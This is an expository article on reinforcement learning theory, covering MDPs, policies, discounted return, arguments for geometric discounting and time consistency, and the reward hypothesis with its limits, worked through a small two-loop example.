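# Optimal policies, discounted return and value functions in reinforcement learning

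## Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called the agent, can learn to act from the consequences of its own actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number, which is higher if the result was good and lower if it was bad. It isn't told what it should have done instead, whereas in supervised learning every training example includes the right answer. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish the field.

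Delayed reward makes actions hard to judge, because a high reward may have nothing to do with the latest action, and an action that earns a high reward now may do damage later. A chess player may lose on move forty because of move twelve. A robot that keeps collecting rubbish while its battery drains does well every minute until it runs out of power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1961 about the "credit-assignment problem", which is how to share out the credit for a success among all the decisions that may have contributed to it. A more basic question is what counts as the best way to behave when actions have delayed effects and the only feedback is a stream of numbers.

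The usual answer is a definition. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected discounted return from any state.

Roughly, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. "Expected" means averaged over whatever is left to chance. Each of these terms involves a choice that someone could have made differently, so each needs a separate explanation, starting with state and policy because the others depend on them.

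### The agent and its environment

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. Written out, the whole history is a single sequence:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The steps are successive decision points and need not be equally spaced in time. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, writes Rₜ for the reward that follows Aₜ, while Sutton and Barto write Rₜ₊₁, so the same formula can have different reward subscripts in the two books.

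The environment is everything outside the agent, which Sutton and Barto take to include anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as a person's muscles would, and the agent is only the part that makes decisions. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still fail at its task, as a person can with a Rubik's cube.

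The reward is one real number per step, and it defines the task. In a maze, a reward of −1 for every step before the exit makes the quickest escape the best result. In chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The computation of the reward counts as part of the environment, even if it runs inside a robot's body, because an agent that could set its own rewards could give itself high ones without doing the task.

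Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. If an agent gets a small bonus for taking its opponent's pieces, for example, it may find a way to collect the bonuses and lose the game. They recommend putting hints about how to achieve the goal elsewhere, for instance in the policy the agent starts with.

A reward measures only how good a single step is. A state can yield a low reward on every visit and still be worth visiting because it leads to states with higher rewards.

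### States and the Markov property

Informally, the state is the information the agent has about its environment when it chooses an action. It could be a set of sensor readings, a position on a board, or something that includes memories of earlier readings. In the theory, the state must also have the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not change the probabilities of the next state and reward.

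A photograph of a chessboard does not quite have the Markov property, because whether a player may castle depends on whether the king has moved before. The photograph does not show this, so the state has to include it separately. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* give a parallel from classical mechanics. The positions of a body alone are not enough to predict where it will be, but its positions and momenta, together with its inertia and the forces turning it, are enough without any knowledge of its past.

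Sutton and Barto describe the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. If the past still matters once the state is known, the state is missing relevant information. This description is sensible, but it understates how demanding the assumption is. Adding more history to the state can always restore the property, but the number of possible states multiplies with every step remembered.

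A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of an environment whose states have this property. It is finite when there are finitely many states, actions and rewards. One function then describes the environment completely:

p(s', r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s' and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s.

For any fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 over all pairs of next state and reward. Summing them over all rewards gives p(s' | s, a), the probability of moving to s'. Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results gives r(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

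Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans and whose battery is either high or low. Suppose it searches while the battery is low. With probability β, the battery lasts and the robot brings in some cans, each worth a reward of 1. With probability 1 − β, the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. If, for illustration, β is 0.9 and a completed search brings in two cans on average, the expected reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5.

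The function p describes only what happens after each action, so we need a policy to specify which action the robot should take.

### Policies

Sutton and Barto write a policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state, so it amounts to a lookup table from states to actions. A stochastic policy spreads the probability over several actions.

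Farahmand starts from a broader definition, in which a policy is a series of rules, one for each time step, and each rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. He then narrows this to Markov policies, which depend only on the current state, and stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step. In most of the literature, "policy" without an adjective means a policy with both properties.

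According to Farahmand, neither a memory nor a clock improves the best performance an agent can reach, provided that it observes the true state of the MDP. This holds even though an agent with them can do things that an agent without them cannot. An agent that sees only part of the state may well need to remember what it saw earlier.

### The two-loop task

A three-state MDP from an exercise in Sutton and Barto shows most of this with numbers. The book names only the top state, so we call the other two L and R. The agent has a choice only at the top, where it can go left or right. L and R each have a single action, which leads back to the top.

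| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | left | 1 | L |
| L | back | 0 | top |
| top | right | 0 | R |
| R | back | 2 | top |

Transitions and rewards are deterministic, so every entry of the dynamics function is 0 or 1. For example, p(L, 1 | top, left) = 1. The task never ends. There are exactly two deterministic policies, "always left" and "always right".

An agent that considers only the immediate reward compares 1 with 0 and picks left every time it returns to the top. But each loop takes two steps, and the left loop yields 1 + 0 = 1 while the right loop yields 0 + 2 = 2. Over a hundred steps from the top, "always left" collects 50 and "always right" collects 100. The agent does worse because it ignores the reward on the second step of each loop.

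The running totals are closer at the start. Over the first five steps, they are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 for "always left" and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 for "always right". Left is ahead after one step, behind after two, level after three, and behind from then on. How much the early lead should matter depends on how much a reward is worth when it comes one step later. Sutton and Barto ask which policy is optimal for three different discount factors, so earning twice as much per loop cannot by itself make "always right" optimal.

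Stochastic policies mix the two deterministic ones by choosing left or right at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the top earns 1.5 per loop on average. An agent that alternates left and right earns the same average, but its policy is not stationary and Markov, because the top state looks the same on every visit and the agent has to remember which way it went last time.

Farahmand's proviso applies here too. Suppose the task stops after three steps. "Always left" collects 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and "always right" collects 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, but going right first and then left collects 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. No rule based only on the agent's location can do this. The number of steps remaining now affects what can still happen, so it belongs in the state. Once the state includes it, a stationary policy is again good enough.

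If the agent's sensor reads only "top" or "away", L and R look alike. The reading is then not a Markov state, because the next reward after "away" is either 0 or 2, depending on the previous action. Combining the reading with the last action restores the Markov property.

### Where the definition came from

These ideas came from work on planning rather than learning. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, was interested in problems such as scheduling production and replacing machinery. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called a policy optimal if it is "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion", which left the criterion open. The classical method was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and keep the best. With two choices at each of twenty stages, there are more than a million sequences. Bellman observed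 that a rule for choosing the next decision from the current state is enough, without working out the whole sequence in advance. Such a rule is the modern notion of a policy.

Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, gave the model its name and most of its present shape. His example was a machine that may produce good or defective items, or break down. The state records how many items the machine has made since anyone last checked each possible source of trouble, and the decision is whether to inspect, repair, replace or carry on. The model has transition probabilities and a payoff or cost at each stage, but no discount. Bellman added these payoffs or costs over N stages and showed that, under certain conditions, the best total grows in proportion to N, so the payoff per step is what matters in the long run.

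Ronald Howard's 1960 book introduced policy iteration, a method that finds an optimal policy by repeatedly improving an existing one. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) credits Howard with solving the discounted problem for finite MDPs and calls the undiscounted case substantially more difficult. He treated that case as the limit of discounted ones. Blackwell also wrote a 1965 paper titled *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (listed in Celebratio Mathematica).

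Research on learning had its roots in the psychology of animal behaviour and for a long time developed separately from dynamic programming. Dynamic programming seemed unhelpful for learning because its methods appeared to need a complete model of the environment, and the simplest of them compute backwards from the end, whereas a learner has to go forwards. There were early exceptions, and Sutton and Barto trace the first discussion of reinforcement learning in terms of MDPs to John Andreae in 1969. In their judgement, the two fields were not fully united until 1989, with the work of Chris Watkins, whose Q-learning algorithm estimates from experience how good each action is. Their textbook, first published in 1998 and much enlarged in 2018, keeps the planners' definition of an optimal policy and applies it to agents that do not have the function p and must rely on the rewards they receive.

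## The return: one number for a stream of rewards

A policy produces a stream of rewards, and streams are hard to compare. In the two-loop task, "always left" is ahead after one step and behind after two. To rank policies, we need a rule that turns the whole stream into one number, called the return. We write Gₜ for the return from all the rewards that arrive after step t.

### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

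Some tasks come to an end. A chess game finishes or a robot gets out of a maze, and the next attempt starts afresh regardless of how the last one went. Sutton and Barto call each attempt an episode. If the last step of the episode is T, the simplest return is a plain sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

T can differ from one episode to the next and is usually unknown in advance. With the maze's reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps the robot takes to escape. A plain sum doesn't always favour speed, though. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and it shows no improvement after some training. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so a faster escape doesn't increase the return.

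Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end. Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks. Farahmand points out that nothing in the real world lasts forever, so an endless task is an idealisation of a very long one. In an endless task, the plain sum of rewards can fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones, because a reward of 1 on every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2. In the two-loop task, both policies have an infinite total, even though "always right" earns twice as much per loop.

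The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, and a reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ⁻¹. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. (Sutton and Barto call γ the discount rate. Economists use that term for the speed at which value falls with delay, so their rate is high when γ is low.)

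One formula can cover both episodic and continuing tasks. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. Suppose an episode has three rewards of 1 and then ends. The undiscounted sum is 3, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Adding zeros forever changes neither result. We can therefore use the infinite sum for both kinds of task, and we can set γ to 1 if every episode ends.

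Some problems can be treated as either episodic or continuing. Sutton and Barto's example is a cart that has to keep a hinged pole upright. If the task is episodic, the reward can be +1 for every step until the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps. If the task is continuing and rewards are discounted, the reward can be −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, so the return is closer to 0 the later the falls come. In both cases, the agent maximizes the return by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

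### The bound, the recursion and the horizon

Suppose that no reward is greater than 1. The return is then at most S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, where γ is below 1. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and

S = 1/(1 − γ)

This bound is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. If the largest possible reward is a positive number other than 1, the bound scales with it.

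The same trick works on any stream of rewards. Taking γ out of every term after the first leaves the return from the next step inside the brackets:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

With this recursion we can work out returns backwards from the end of an episode. Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises has γ = 0.5 and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return is 0 after the last reward and 2 just before it. One step earlier it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, then 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and at the start −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. Each return needs only one reward and the return we have just computed, a relation that most methods for estimating values depend on.

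The table gives the present worth of a reward of 1 that arrives after a delay.

| Steps until the reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.914 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.370 | 0.906 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards a hundred steps away. People often call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. The diagonal of the table shows that a reward at the horizon still has a bit more than a third of its full weight. A little over a third of the total weight also lies beyond the horizon, so it is not a cut-off. To cover 99 per cent of the total weight, an agent has to look 44, 459 or 4,603 steps ahead for the three values of γ.

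The horizon is measured in steps, so its duration depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of ten seconds. If its designer increases the rate to a hundred actions a second and keeps γ the same, the horizon shrinks to one second, and γ has to rise to about 0.999 to restore it. Small changes in γ also have large effects when γ is near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10 per cent.

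We can now give each policy in the two-loop task a single number. Starting at the top, "always left" receives 1, 0, 1, 0, … and "always right" receives 0, 2, 0, 2, …. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

always left: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 1/0.19 = 5.263

always right: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ²) = 1.8/0.19 = 9.474

The recursion confirms the second figure. From R, the agent receives 2 and goes back to the top, so the return from R is 2 + 0.9 × 9.474 = 10.526. From the top, the agent receives 0 and moves to R, so the return is 0.9 × 10.526 = 9.474. The return for "always right" is higher by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2 because its reward comes one step later in each loop. That factor is 2γ, so "always left" is better when γ is below 0.5.

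### Reasons for discounting

If the choice of γ can change which policy is optimal, discounting should have a good justification. The literature contains several, some better than others.

We introduced discounting to keep the sum finite, but any γ below 1 does that, so this reason doesn't help us choose between 0.9 and 0.99. There are also other ways to avoid infinite totals. Bellman's 1957 paper looked at the payoff per step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a proposal to drop discounting and consider only environments whose expected rewards shrink over time. Episodic tasks that are sure to end don't have this problem.

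A more substantial reason to discount is that the process may stop. Suppose the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each reward. The agent is sure of the next reward, gets the one after it with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. The expected total of its undiscounted rewards is then exactly the discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, the process yields ten rewards on average before it stops, and an agent that always goes right in the two-loop task collects 9.474 on average. Lloyd Shapley included this possibility in his 1953 model of stochastic games, in which play has a positive chance of ending at every move. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) uses the same interpretation to connect reinforcement learning with evolutionary biology, where an animal may die before it can reproduce.

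This gives γ a measurable meaning, but the measurements often disagree with the γ in use. Tannira and Bettencourt report that the risk of death alone accounts for discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as the ones people and animals show. For a program in a simulator that never breaks down, the chance of stopping that γ implies does not exist. Real risks also tend to depend on what the agent does. The can-collecting robot is more likely to run flat if it searches on a low battery than if it recharges, and a single γ cannot represent that difference. The risk belongs in the transition probabilities, where the robot can reduce it by choosing a different action.

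Discounting may instead express a preference for having things sooner. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the weighted sum of future rewards in 1937 as a model of how people value the future. According to Pitis, Tjalling Koopmans was the first to derive such a model from axioms about a person's preferences, in 1960. Farahmand illustrates the preference with a choice between a cookie today and a cookie tomorrow, and also gives the example of inflation. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, a dollar next year buys what 1/1.05 dollars, or about 95 cents, buys now.

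It is less clear whose preference this is when the agent is a machine. Someone who wants cans off the floor may care about next month's cans as much as today's. If early delivery does matter, the designer can give it a larger reward, with no need for γ. Lattimore and Hutter report this argument and find it elegant, but they observe that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the model had little empirical support as a description of people. Pitis doesn't think this counts against discounting as a standard of rational choice, since people are often irrational. That is fair, but the case for the standard then has to rest on something other than human behaviour.

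Finally, discounting can make learning easier. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, reinforcement learning treats γ mostly as a setting chosen for computational convenience. One convenience is that a lower γ reduces the variance of the return. If every reward includes independent random noise with variance 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 for γ = 0.9, 50 for γ = 0.99 and 500 for γ = 0.999. If an action's only effect is to raise the next reward by 1, the agent has to detect that same small difference under about 100 times as much variance when γ is 0.999 as when it is 0.9.

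Here the designer cares about the distant future but discounts later rewards to make the training problem easier, so the discount is no longer part of the goal. An agent that solves this more short-sighted problem perfectly may still do badly by the designer's own standard. Of all these reasons for discounting, only a real chance of stopping or a real preference for sooner rewards makes a particular γ the right one for the task.

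### Why the weights are powers of γ

Of these reasons, only a constant chance of stopping explains why the weights should be 1, γ, γ² and so on. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … also keep the sum finite and favour sooner rewards. Another argument for powers of γ concerns whether an agent keeps to its plans.

Let w(k) be the weight of a reward at a delay of k steps, and suppose that the agent applies the same weights afresh at every step. It has to choose between a reward X at delay k and a larger reward Y one step after that. It prefers to wait for Y if

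w(k + 1)/w(k) > X/Y

One step later, both rewards are a step closer and the test becomes w(k)/w(k − 1) > X/Y. If these two ratios of weights differ, we can choose X and Y so that X/Y falls between them, and the agent reverses its preference without learning anything new. Preventing this for every pair of rewards requires the ratio to be the same at every delay. If we call this ratio γ, each weight is γ times the one before, which is called geometric discounting.

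Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955. They call a discount time-consistent if the plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe people, fails the test. A reward at a delay of d days has weight 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ means less patience. Lattimore and Hutter mention a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 tomorrow. Taking κ = 0.2 for illustration reproduces it:

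| Days until the $100 | Present worth of $100 | Present worth of $110, a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/7 = 14.29 | 110/7.2 = 15.28 |
| 5 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.67 |

The person plans to wait, is indifferent when the $100 is five days away, and takes the $100 when it arrives. With geometric discounting, the choice depends only on whether 110γ is more than 100, so someone whose daily γ is above 0.909 waits, whichever day we ask.

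An agent that keeps changing its plan can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe a single prize that grows while the agent leaves it alone, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. One agent gives full weight to the next two steps and none to anything later. It prefers 2/3 on the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. Then it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it waits again, and it never takes the prize. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the prize is worth 0.5 now, 0.6 after one wait, 0.6075 after two and 0.583 after three. This agent plans to wait twice and take 3/4, and it does so without ever revising its plan.

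That example is extreme. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious problems from this seem rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games offer a prize that keeps growing. They also prove that a very nearly consistent discount leaves the agent only slightly worse off, so rounding errors in γ are harmless.

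Geometric weights are the only consistent ones if the agent must apply the same weights at every age, but other weights can be consistent if they may change with age. Lattimore and Hutter show that a discount is consistent exactly when the agent's later weights for the remaining rewards are its original weights for them multiplied by a positive constant. An agent that counts every reward equally until a fixed date and ignores all later rewards meets this condition. So does one that gives the reward at age t a weight of 1/t², counting from the start of its life. For this second agent, a reward ten steps away has a quarter of the weight of an immediate one at age 10, and 83 per cent at age 100. The agent grows more patient as it ages but still keeps to its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this kind of discount because its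 horizon grows. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to a class of time-consistent discounts that includes geometric discounting. When the weights change with age, the agent's age affects its choices, so it needs a clock. With a fixed γ, the agent faces the same problem each time it visits a given state.

Hyperbolic discounting isn't necessarily irrational either. Tannira and Bettencourt show that it can come from uncertainty about the chance of stopping. Suppose that this chance is either 50 per cent or 1 per cent per step, and the agent considers both equally likely. A reward one step away has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.745 of arriving, so the first step of delay reduces its value by about a quarter. The step from ten to eleven reduces it by only about 1 per cent, because a process that has survived ten steps almost certainly has the low risk. Averaging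 over a suitable range of risks gives the hyperbolic formula exactly. The agent can keep to its plans if it treats its own survival as evidence that the risk is low, because its later weights are then the old ones multiplied by a constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition. It may reverse them only if it ignores that evidence and starts again from the original curve at each step.

### When one γ is not enough

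The argument from time consistency assumes that the weights depend only on delay, and shows that they should then be geometric. Pitis looks at the more general question of what the weights should depend on, by asking what a rational agent's preferences must be like and then which discounts fit them.

The objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a plan for what to do from there. Four of Pitis's seven axioms are the standard ones for choice under uncertainty, which let us give each pair a number, its utility. Another axiom makes the agent indifferent between plans that lead to exactly the same behaviour. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank plans for the next step in the same order before and after it takes the current action. The last axiom, horizon continuity, makes what happens after n steps matter less and less as n grows. From these Pitis derives an equation for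 the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following a plan:

U(s, a, plan) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state, plan)

It has the same form as the recursion for the return, but Γ(s, a) replaces γ and can vary with the state and action. Every ordinary MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies the seven axioms, but they do not imply that Γ is the same everywhere, so a fixed γ requires that further assumption.

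Pitis's example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Suppose that one more step on the high path, before a planned descent, lowers the plan's utility from 70 to 60. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that step has to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and receiving −3 on every step forever gives a discounted total of −30. Suppose also that one more step on the middle path lowers a plan's utility from 80 to 70. The same calculation gives a reward of −2 per step and a total of −20 for staying on that path forever. These totals, which Pitis reports for γ = 0.9, rank the middle path above the high one, although their original utilities were 0 and 50. Pitis shows that no other fixed γ matches the original utilities either, at least with one state per path.

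A variable discount solves the problem. On the high path, a reward of 25 with Γ = 0.5 gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for one more step and 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50 for staying forever. On the middle path, a reward of 0 with Γ = 0.875 gives 70 and 0 for the same two options. Γ can even exceed 1 in places, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run. Meyer and Epstein ruled this out in earlier derivations because utilities would grow without limit if an agent repeated the same action in the same state forever. Pitis answers that many such sequences are impossible, like a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move every turn, and that a rational agent needn't have preferences about them.

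How much this matters depends on how seriously we take the utilities. An agent only chooses between plans that start from its current state, so its choices don't directly reveal how it compares being on the high path with being on the middle one. Pitis admits this and treats the comparison as one a designer might make before switching the agent on.

Pitis proves a result in favour of the fixed discount. For any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards makes the highest achievable return equal to the highest achievable utility in every state and for every action. The policy the designer most prefers then also maximises the discounted return. But to work out those rewards, the designer has to know the utility of acting optimally from every state, which is most of what the agent was supposed to find out. The match also holds only for optimal behaviour, so among suboptimal policies, a higher return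 can go with a lower utility, as it does on the cliff.

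## Why the return is averaged

Each deterministic policy in the two-loop task has only one possible return from the top, so ranking the two policies means comparing two numbers. In most tasks, the return varies from run to run. The policy can cause some of this variation. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose a loop each time it reaches the top, its return with γ = 0.9 has a mean of 7.368 and a standard deviation of 0.68. The environment can add more variation. For example, the can-collecting robot sometimes runs out of charge when it searches on a low battery.

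The standard definition ranks policies only by their mean return, E[Gₜ]. Two policies with the same mean return are equally good under this definition, however much their returns vary.

### A gamble in the right loop

Suppose the right loop pays 4 or 0 with equal chance, instead of a certain 2, and each payment is independent of the others. The mean payment is still 2, so the mean return is still 9.474. The payment has a variance of 4, and the weights on successive payments are γ, γ³, γ⁵ and so on. The variance of the return is therefore

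4(γ² + γ⁶ + γ¹⁰ + …) = 4γ²/(1 − γ⁴) = 3.24/0.3439 = 9.42

and the standard deviation is the square root of this, about 3.07.

| Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Lowest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 5.263 | 0 | 5.263 |
| always right, certain 2 | 9.474 | 0 | 9.474 |
| always right, 4 or 0 | 9.474 | 3.07 | 0 |

A worst-case criterion, which compares the lowest possible returns, now favours left. This criterion is severe, because the return is exactly 0 only if every payment is 0 forever. But low returns are possible. The probability of ten empty loops in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the return is then at most 2.30. A milder criterion, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, favours left when the multiple exceeds 1.37. Under the standard definition, "always right" is still optimal.

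The gamble makes no difference to the mean because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

E[Gₜ] = E[Rₜ₊₁] + γE[Rₜ₊₂] + γ²E[Rₜ₊₃] + …

This holds even if the rewards depend on one another. We can therefore replace every random reward with its expected value r(s, a) without changing any policy's expected return. The same replacement can change a policy's worst-case return and the standard deviation of its return.

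Besides being convenient, the mean suits a task that will be repeated many times, since the average return over many independent runs approaches it. This is a good argument for a chess program but a weaker one for an agent that gets a single attempt. A single endless run does not replace many runs either, because with γ = 0.9 the first few loops get most of the weight in the return, so the agent never makes up for bad luck at the start.

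Averaging can also leave several policies tied for optimal. If the top state offered the certain 2 and the gamble as separate actions, both would be optimal. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) observes that optimal policies all have the same expected return but can differ drastically in variance, so two successful training runs may produce agents with very different risks.

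### The reward hypothesis

Averaging is part of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. He proposed in 2004 that we can treat any goal or purpose as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

This combines three claims. One number per step has to cover everything that matters, so a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use need a common scale. These numbers have to be added over time, perhaps with discounting. Policies have to be judged only by the mean of the total. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an investor may measure everything in money and add it up, yet refuse to judge a gamble by its average.

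In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the distribution it gives always ranks at least as high. The ranking must satisfy five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four in their theory of rational choice, and the fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new.

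| Axiom | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, one is better or they are equally good | Outcomes that cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged | Limits that apply only to an average |
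| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t) | Goals for which the past changes the order of possible futures |

Independence is the least obvious of these. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss that yields an apple or chocolate to a toss with the same odds that yields a banana or chocolate.

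Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions unpredictably. The bonus makes a random choice between two equally good actions better than either action alone, which violates the independence axiom if the axiom covers the agent's own random choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restricts the axiom to chance in the environment, and entropy bonuses then follow from the axioms.

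The first four axioms hold exactly when some utility function u gives every history a number and the ranking goes by the mean of u. This justifies averaging utility, which need not be proportional to money or anything else we can measure. Averaging therefore still allows for caution about risk: a person who prefers a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000 can satisfy all four axioms, because the second million may add less utility than the first.

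These axioms already let us define a reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each one may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas the reward in an MDP depends only on the current step.

The fifth axiom removes that dependence. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

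for every step t and all continuations A and B. Rearranging gives u(t then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t then B) − γ(t)u(B), so this difference is the same for every continuation. If we call it r(t), then

u(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

which is the recursion for the discounted return. For example, let A be worth 10 and B worth 4, with γ(t) = 0.9 and r(t) = 1. After the step t, they are worth 10 and 4.6, and the gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4.

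Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a reward and a discount of this form. The goal determines the discount, which can differ from step to step, as in Pitis's result. Setting γ(t) to 1 at every step covers plain totals and long-run averages.

The theorem settles the hypothesis only for people who accept its account of goals. Two of its assumptions are that goals are preferences over outcomes and that those preferences determine how policies are ranked. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) classifies both as semantic axioms and calls for work on alternatives.

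### Goals that no reward expresses

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start instead from particular goals that people may want an agent to pursue. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. A weaker test would require only that the reward make the desired policies optimal. Some reward can always do this for a single deterministic, stationary policy, but there are sets of policies that no Markov reward singles out as optimal. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training seldom finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

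Their first result concerns tasks with several objectives. For illustration, let the left loop deliver food to one village and the right loop to another. Each delivery counts as 1 on the first step of its loop, and we want to do as well as possible for the village with the lower expected discounted total. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Policy | First village | Second village | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
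| always left | 5.263 | 0 | 0 |
| always right | 0 | 5.263 | 0 |
| fair coin at the top | 2.632 | 2.632 | 2.632 |

The coin-flip policy is the best of these policies. But under any scalar Markov reward on these states, its expected return is exactly halfway between those of the two deterministic policies, so it can't be higher than both, and no such reward expresses the goal.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, so does some weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from special cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities between objectives, goals that count how many targets a policy meets, or goals that maximise one quantity while keeping another above a threshold. Skalse and Abate compare the result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members'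 utilities.

Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals violate the independence axiom. In the village example, "always left" and "always right" are equally bad, so the axiom implies that tossing a coin once at the start to choose between them should be no better. But the coin toss raises the lower expected total to 2.632.

Limits on averages also conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy balance at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 with a balance of 0, plan B earns 2 with a balance of −1, and plan C earns nothing and gains 1 unit of energy. A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But if we mix each half and half with C, both mixtures stay within the limit, and the one with B is better because it earns 1 while the one with A earns 0.5.

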